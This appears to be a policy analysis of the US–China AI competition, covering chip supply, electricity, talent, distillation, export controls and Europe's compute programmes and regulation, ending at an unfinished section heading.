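China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the supply of chips determines how much of it AI can use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts, or a little over one kilowatt each. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 of its chips, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Even at four times OpenAI's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 4 gigawatts, which China can easily supply.

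The United States has the opposite problem. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs suggests power could become a bottleneck for American AI after decades of underinvestment in the grid. A company that has bought chips but cannot connect its data centre to the grid gets no compute from them.

China's electricity could therefore become an advantage once Chinese companies have many more chips. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Even at OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, running those chips would take 13 to 20 gigawatts, which would favor a country that can build power stations quickly. Large chip imports could make electricity an advantage sooner. McGuire calculates that three million H200s delivered in one year would provide more compute than China could make annually until at least 2028.

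### Researchers

More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, 80,000 Hours says, and many now work for American laboratories. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

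The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This figure counts new arrivals from all countries, while the finding that the United States keeps most of its Chinese researchers follows people who had already arrived by 2019, so they can both be true. If this pattern continues, the US advantage will shrink slowly. Neither figure covers researchers who never left China, and 80,000 Hours says that more and more graduates are staying there to work.

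Qian writes that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. The shortage of chips makes hiring even harder, since researchers with little compute cannot test many of their ideas. More chips would let China's present researchers run more experiments and make its laboratories more attractive to researchers abroad. DeepSeek's results suggest that a small team trained largely in China can do excellent work, so a lack of talent is probably not why Chinese models are behind.

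### Data

China's large population and surveillance state give it less of an advantage in training data than people often assume. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it from the internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' data collectors. Chinese and American laboratories therefore pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, material, as Qian explains.

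Post-training then teaches the text predictor to do useful work. Developers show it good answers, or give it tasks such as fixing a program and reward it when the result passes a test. Qian quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. Post-training requires difficult tasks, reliable ways of checking the answers, and often experts to write both. A million hours of camera footage would be of little use. China's industry for post-training data is at a much earlier stage than America's, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised material.

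China may have better data for machines that do physical work. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open-weight models spread quickly through Chinese factories, warehouses and robots, and that their use there produces data other developers cannot easily obtain. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. This could give China a lead in robotics, but it would help much less with the coding, mathematics and cyber skills that dominate current comparisons of frontier models.

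### Whether China's position will improve

The best reason to expect an improvement is that China is rapidly expanding its memory production. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis forecasts in which CXMT goes from 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times. The technology research company Futurum is more optimistic in *Escape Velocity*. It puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind, compared with Epoch's estimate of two, and sees a chance to catch up in 2028.

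Huawei is also making up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will link 8,192 chips, and the extra power this takes need not be an obstacle because China has abundant electricity. The chips do best at running finished models, which often depends more on how fast data moves to and from memory than on how fast the chip calculates. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM, compared with 1% measured by computing power.

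The software for Huawei's Ascend chips is weak, but it may improve with use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete the training even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Export controls now push more Chinese laboratories to use Ascend, and the problems they report help Huawei improve the software. In a possible sign of progress, Gul writes that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The claim still needs checking, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether training on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, as Meituan describes, is technically plausible.

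The main problem with this optimistic case is that Nvidia's chips are improving too. By 2028, Epoch expects them to deliver nine times as much processing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. This would cancel out much of China's progress in memory production. Even Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, is only 12 to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

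On these forecasts, China is unlikely to catch up in compute this decade unless it can import far more chips. They are less informative about what China could do with the compute it has. Output in the 2030 scenario would still be 14 to 20 times Huawei's in 2026. That might not be enough to overtake American laboratories, but it would let China run good models for many more companies and government offices.

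China's many competing laboratories are another possible advantage. Gul argues that China could stay in the contest even if one or two failed, and that any of dozens could produce a surprise. Open-weight models add to this advantage, because a laboratory can start from a competitor's work. AI Proem's newsletter article *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an account in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others concentrate on post-training. But dozens of laboratories have to share a small supply of chips, so few have enough for the largest training runs. And if most of them build on DeepSeek's models, they would lose much of the benefit once DeepSeek stopped publishing its best ones.

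## How Chinese laboratories stay close, and what export controls achieve

Chinese laboratories have trailed by only seven months on average, although based on compute alone they should be about 13 months behind. They make up the difference by quickly adopting others' advances and doing good research of their own. They would have far less than a sixteenth of America's compute if they had only Chinese chips.

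### American chips in Chinese hands

By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Renting is the biggest channel for this compute, because a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own in a data centre anywhere in the world. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

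The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, China's best model of mid-2026, on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken illicitly from American laboratories. McGuire relays both claims in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Other American chips enter China itself. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers bring in more powerful chips. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

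The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, rented chips, and foreign factories that make chips for suspected Chinese front companies.

### What distillation saves

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts, takes a great deal of compute. Distillation takes much less, because the second developer starts from finished solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model that scored 14.6% on a mathematics test, and 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. DeepSeek was copying its own work, so the experiment shows how well distillation works but isn't evidence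 of wrongdoing.

The dispute is over adversarial distillation, roughly the copying of a model without its developer's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes this from authorised distillation. According to the legal research group LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. About 13 million came from MiniMax, whose campaign concentrated on programming. In September, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, most of them from Alibaba. Better detection could account for some of the increase.

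All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. There is also some evidence from China, but it is weak. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max that identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 that named OpenAI as its creator, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A model could also produce such answers after training on web pages that quote American chatbots.

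Reuters found better evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The documents show Chinese researchers using American models to write answers and code, companies building software to automate the process, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Most of this evidence concerns small, specialised models, so it doesn't establish how much the best Chinese models have benefited from distillation.

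CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can distil from that one. Distillation also generates the training data on American servers, which leaves Chinese developers more of their own compute for other uses.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of making open models. But defending the technique does not address the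 accusation about fraudulent accounts.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, went further than a denial and banned the company's AI division from distilling any other company's models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did so because he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House and thought that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly put ByteDance ahead. A former ByteDance researcher said that some laboratories copied Claude "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data.

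### Ideas, cheaper data and Chinese research

Even a laboratory that never copies a model benefits from being second. Researchers talk, change jobs and work out from public information how a competitor got its results. Epoch AI adds that knowing something can be done helps, because laboratories then work on repeating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories likewise followed OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers.

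A laboratory that can wait also pays less for training material. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. According to ChinaTalk, the suppliers often sell the same material more widely some months later, at much lower prices.

Chinese researchers also contribute original work. In written testimony to the House committee on the CCP, Kyle Chan said that distillation can improve models only so far and that American researchers recognise Chinese laboratories' innovations as genuine. One of these is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which makes a model cheaper to run by compressing what it must keep in memory as it processes text.

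It is harder to show that such work helps China catch up. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that laboratories with little compute have no obvious reason to find better methods faster than those with a lot, since finding them takes experiments, which need compute. American laboratories can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes, so a published innovation improves models on both sides and changes the gap between them only temporarily. It may still help the side with fewer chips more if it relieves a shortage the other side does not have.

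### Turning compute into months

ChinaTalk explains how IFP arrived at its 13-month figure. IFP starts from the top American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and extrapolates from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

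A simple formula shows how a ratio of compute becomes a number of months. It is only an illustration and not IFP's own method:

months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The growth factor g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. If a laboratory uses four times as much computing as a year ago and its software is 3.25 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 13-fold. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute, which was ln(R)/ln(g) years ago.

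A ratio of 16 and growth by a factor of 13 a year give a lead of 13 months. The growth factor was chosen to produce that result, so the match does not confirm IFP's estimate. Halving the ratio to 8 shortens the lead by about three months. Cutting it to 4 reduces the lead to 6.5 months, which is why 80,000 Hours can compare distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

| Compute ratio | Lead if growth is 5× a year | Lead if growth is 13× a year | Lead if growth is 60× a year |
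|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.5 months | 9.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 16 | 20.7 months | 13.0 months | 8.1 months |
| 100 | 34.3 months | 21.5 months | 13.5 months |

The growth rate matters as much as the ratio, and nobody knows it well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that relaxing some assumptions changes estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. The highest rate in the table comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A critic replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models were bound to look efficient by comparison. But if the compute needed to match a known result really does fall much faster than the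 compute needed to achieve a new one, a follower needs less time than a formula with a single growth rate suggests.

The formula also leaves out copying, differences in talent and data, and how each side divides its compute between training models and serving customers. It assumes that the ratio stays constant, although one year's models depend on the previous year's chips. It also requires the ratio between the leading laboratories, which is less certain than the ratio between the two countries.

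The IFP estimate fits the measured lag too closely. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, so published ideas, cheaper data and China's own research appear to contribute nothing. ChinaTalk thinks the whole benefit of fast following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. It also adds two months for unreleased models, which brings the American lead to nine months. If both the nine and the 13 are right, only four months remain for distillation and everything else combined, which is less than ChinaTalk's estimate for fast following. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the 13 is the least reliable.

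IFP's own policy report gives different figures: a tenfold advantage in compute, a lead of about eight months, and about seven more if American companies could stop distillation. It attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and the industry has an interest in a high number. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also says that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a lag of three to six months. Distillation probably narrows the gap by several months, but there is little basis for a more precise estimate.

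By the same formula, American chips may help China as much as distillation does. Reducing the American advantage from 50-fold to tenfold shortens the American lead by seven or eight months. IFP notes that a small model learns less from a large teacher model than a bigger one would, so a laboratory with fewer chips also gains less from distillation.

### American policy since 2022

The US government has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since the first restrictions of October 2022. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this included renting the chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced a few months later that it would not enforce the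 rule.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay within the export limits. The Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it there in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant the licences. In January 2026, the administration approved sales of the much more powerful H200. But Beijing told Chinese AI companies to wait, because it wanted to protect China's own chip industry.

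The biggest change to the rules on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, introduced the rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of compute. That amount is far too small to train a frontier model. It equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

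Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but BIS may still revise it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

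Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, because companies had rented out chips for years under what looked like a legal exception. Anthropic, which favours strict controls, wrote in May 2026 that the law did not cover remote access.

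Congress was considering three further measures when IFP published its report in late summer 2026:

- The MATCH Act would extend controls on immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which China's chipmakers depend on, to the whole country. It would require the administration to win over allied governments or act alone. Its sponsors planned to attach it to the annual defence bill.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, so that a president could not relax them as easily.
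- The Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way of confirming their location, to make smuggling harder.

Washington has fewer tools against distillation. In spring 2026, the White House published a memo on distillation, which Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to theft.

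The American laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on their own, hiding their models' full reasoning from customers and looking for signs of mass copying. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation. It says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These are the companies' early figures, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around the defences. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect programming skills, because customers have to see the code they are paying for.

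### Whether the controls work

Export controls have so far most clearly limited how many people Chinese companies can serve. CFR argues that the low price of DeepSeek's V4 hardly mattered at its release, because the company had too little compute to supply the model to large numbers of customers. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic selected that quotation, and Chinese executives have their own reasons to want the controls lifted, but the remark contradicts the official Chinese position that the controls are futile.

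Enforcement has also changed behaviour. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported spare capacity in Asian data centres that had served Chinese customers. Both reports are consistent with the new rule working as intended, but a few weeks is too short to see an effect on the quality of Chinese models.

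The record before 2026 is harder to interpret. When DeepSeek released R1, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and others said that export controls had failed. Zhang Yaqin estimates that the gap shrank from years to months while the controls were in force, but CFR credits them with helping to secure the seven-month American lead. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies also had stockpiles and could rent the same chips abroad, so the period is better evidence about leaky controls than about strict ones.

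Huang also objects to the controls' long-run effects. He argues that Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of them, and that America should sell China more chips to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Nvidia would profit from this, but the argument is plausible, since laboratories that switch to Huawei's chips help improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek is now moving its programs from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls.

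Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the H200, evidently because Chinese officials believe that imported chips would take business from Huawei, as Huang's reasoning implies. But this reluctance also means that America cannot keep China dependent just by offering to sell, because Beijing can refuse when its own industry is ready. Extra demand for Huawei's chips also has little effect while shortages of memory and lithography machines limit how many it can make. The case against controls is therefore stronger for chips than for chipmaking equipment. Even for chips, selling to China now leaves fewer for Nvidia's American customers, who already cannot get all the compute they want.

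Supporters of stricter controls expect a much longer lead. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure one of 12 to 24 months, and IFP sees more than two years as the best case. At a growth rate of 13, the formula requires a compute ratio of 169 for a lead of two years, with no help to China from distillation, published ideas or cheaper data. The lower end of Anthropic's range is much more believable. In March 2025, the think tank CSIS had already called a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic, as Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.*

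Theft could also end a long lead suddenly. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal a model's weights and that American companies cannot prevent it. The weights are the model itself, so they are far more valuable than anything a competitor can collect through distillation. A government that obtained them would still need chips to run the model, but not the much larger amount of compute and research that went into making it.

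## What Europe has and what it lacks

The European Union's best model of summer 2026 was 15 months behind the American frontier when it came out, three times as far behind as China's best. Europe mainly lacks companies that can spend tens of billions on chips before anyone has paid to use them. Export controls cannot explain the gap, because European companies can buy the Nvidia chips that the United States withholds from China. A lack of customers cannot explain it either, because the EU is a rich market of some 450 million people.

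### Mistral and ASML

Mistral AI of Paris is the only company in the EU whose general-purpose models come anywhere near the frontier. Its three founders previously worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. Such careers are common, because European universities train good AI researchers and American companies hire many of them, often for offices in London or Paris.

In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Developers, security specialists and governments tested the model for about three weeks before Mistral published the weights. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding.

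Those 4,000 chips had the computing power of at most 16,000 H100s, about 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the 1% figure is not a comparison of training runs. Still, it suggests that a European laboratory can produce a large, modern model with few chips, as DeepSeek did in China.

Mistral also raised €3 billion in 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the round as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and Nvidia and several American funds also invested. Deutsche Telekom put in €100 million, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026.

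Given that difference in budgets, Mistral has changed what it sells. *Evropa si kupuje kontrolu*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes the company's shift from wanting to be Europe's OpenAI to offering a platform for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that the customer controls. A bank or ministry can run Mistral's models on its own machines, where no supplier can read its data or cut it off.

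ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led Mistral's previous funding round in September 2025, investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the shares. Later share issues will have diluted that stake somewhat. ASML also gives Europe its strongest position in the AI supply chain, but its customers run most of its EUV machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on America and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

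### Compute, capital and electricity

The US Federal Reserve estimated that in October 2025 the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. All other countries shared the remaining 12%, so the EU's share must be smaller than that. European companies own even less, because American firms own some of the data centres in Europe.

Capital is the main reason. The EU's largest computing programme, the "gigafactories", would invest about €30 billion of public and private money over several years, most of it not yet committed. Chinese internet companies may invest more than twice as much in data centres in 2026 alone, and American companies far more.

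Electricity is a smaller handicap. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, found in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that companies in the EU pay two to three times as much for power as American ones. A rough calculation shows what this means for AI:

- An advanced chip with its cooling draws one to two kilowatts. If European power costs ten cents more per kilowatt-hour, the chip costs an extra €900 to €1,800 a year to run.
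- The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 to 5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). With 75,000 to 100,000 chips per site, that is about €50,000 per chip.
- Over five years, the dearer power would therefore add roughly 9 to 18% to the investment.

An extra cost of that size hurts a company that rents out computing time at a thin margin, but it cannot account for an American lead of six times or more over the whole EU.

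### Dependence on American suppliers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU's cloud market, and the share of European providers has fallen to 13%, according to a European Parliament study cited in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. The EU gets over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure from elsewhere, according to its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

This creates two political risks. The first is that the US CLOUD Act lets authorities require American companies to hand over data in some circumstances. A legal opinion the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry concluded that this includes data stored in Europe. The second risk is that a service stops. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off", as Matheson's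 *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports.

Van Lanschot also said that it was a court today and could be a ministry, a hospital or a grid operator tomorrow, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. He was apparently referring to the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft e-mail account in 2025 after the American government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court. Shutting down all services to an allied country would be far more drastic, and American companies would lose a great deal of business. But a threat can work without being carried out, and a government whose offices cannot function without American cloud services has reason to give way early.

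In response, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The act would speed up permits for data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity in five to seven years. It would also use public purchasing to support European cloud providers. The act sorts cloud services into levels of sovereignty. The lowest level requires only that data stay in European data centres, and the Commission expects this to be enough for 70% of government data. The second level, for another 20%, requires that no foreign state be able to switch the service off. Only the third level and above, which would cover about a tenth of the data, require providers to be headquartered and controlled in the EU.

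American companies could therefore keep most of this business. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concludes that the law is more likely to preserve the present market than to change it. The draft also sets no limits on who may build the new data centres. If American companies build them, Europe gains capacity without becoming more independent. Yet some companies, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

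### Money announced and capacity running

In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, of which private investors had pledged €150 billion. In April its AI Continent Action Plan brought together the EU's projects for computing, data and skills. Two kinds of computing site are central to it. AI factories give start-ups, researchers and public bodies advice and access to shared supercomputers. Gigafactories would be much larger, and private consortia would build and run them.

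| Programme | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers | Shared machines for research and industry | 12 in place |
| AI factories | 19 sites | The EU is still setting them up |
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, about €30 billion | Tender open, no winners, €1 billion of EU money firm |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Triple data-centre capacity | Parliament and member states still have to agree |

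The first two rows come from EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, and it runs the gigafactory tender. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum size as 75,000 advanced chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones. EuroHPC's rules say a gigafactory must have three to four times as many chips as the most powerful existing AI factory, so that factory presumably has around 25,000.

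At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would hold 600,000 chips in total. If these were average Nvidia chips of 2026, they would have the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but well below the combined 6.1 million that five American laboratories used. The sites will probably not open before 2028, since construction should start in 2027 and take up to 18 months.

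The gigafactory programme's deadlines have slipped repeatedly. The Commission hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but it didn't open the tender until July 2026, with bids due by 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because member states had not finished their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites is 30 December, after a further extension reported in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

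Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay "very regrettable" but hoped that projects could start within a year. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she also said the Commission had expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77. An expression of interest cost nothing to submit, whereas a bid commits a consortium to spending billions.

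The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which guarantees its owners some revenue, but they will not pay for construction directly. The EU's purchases are limited to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states have to contribute at least as much, which could bring public support to 34%. But Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's interviews with participants, notes that the percentage applies only to the AI chips. It excludes buildings, grid connections, staff and electricity, so the public share of the total cost is smaller.

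The budget makes this riskier for investors. For a large site, The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists up to €200 million of EU money in the first phase and €800 million in the second. Only the first phase has firm funding, because the second depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and is still being negotiated by governments. If member states only match the EU's share, the firm public money covers about a tenth of the cost of a €4 billion site.

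Participants also doubt that there will be enough customers. Few European companies want to rent thousands of chips to train their own models. The tender calls for half the capacity to be used for training, but the experts interviewed estimated that about 30% of demand is for training and 70% is for running finished models. Deutsche Telekom remained wary of the economics even as other telecoms companies formed consortia, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

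The tender's solution is to let large foreign cloud companies sign up as anchor customers, and their services need not meet all of the sites' sovereignty conditions. So a gigafactory could end up renting much of its space to Amazon or Microsoft, at least at first. The chips will also be American. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them.

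### Does the AI Act hold Europe back?

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations have further duties, including assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. The act also sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever the size of the model.

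Large 4 probably exceeds the threshold. Nvidia rates chips of the kind Mistral used at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 4,000 chips running for two months perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The strictest rules for models therefore probably apply to Europe's own laboratory as well as to American companies many times its size.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's main obligations by two years. They had an interest in lighter rules, but part of their case is convincing. Legal work costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a European start-up has to follow the rules in its home market before it has grown elsewhere. Unclear rules can also delay products. Meta kept some multimodal models out of the EU in 2024, citing regulation,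 though it objected largely to data protection law, which is much older than the AI Act.

The act is still a poor explanation for Europe's overall position. American companies were far ahead before it took effect. Britain has no comparable law, yet it has no British-owned laboratory at the frontier. China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023, and its laboratories are much closer to the American ones than Mistral is. This evidence does not rule out real harm from the act, since countries differ in many other ways. But repealing it would not give Mistral more chips, which are its scarcest resource.

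The act could matter more for companies that apply AI than for those that build models, because its high-risk rules cover how AI is used. That would be awkward for the Commission, which increasingly sees applications as Europe's best chance.

### The United Kingdom

London is home to DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, but Google has owned it since 2014. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, a hundred times what Mistral had for Large 4. Comparisons between countries count DeepMind's models as American, which is right for most purposes because Google decides what to release and to whom. Britain gets skilled jobs, tax revenue and a pool of researchers who sometimes leave to found companies.

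The British government's own strength is in testing. Its AI Security Institute, one of the two agencies that tested Kimi K3, also tests leading American models, in some cases before their release. Few other governments can check for themselves what a new model can do. The institute gives the government knowledge of frontier models and some influence over safety practice, but no control over the technology. It depends on agreements with the companies for early access, and it cannot tell them whether to release a model.

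Britain has had no vote on European technology law since it left the EU, although British companies may have to follow that law. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* warns that the Parliament's draft would extend the cloud rules from public bodies to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and transport. A provider controlled from London would seem to fail the test of EU control required at the higher levels. British firms can still take part in European projects. The cloud company Nscale, for example, belongs to the Nordic and Baltic consortium bidding for a gigafactory.

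### Which strategy?

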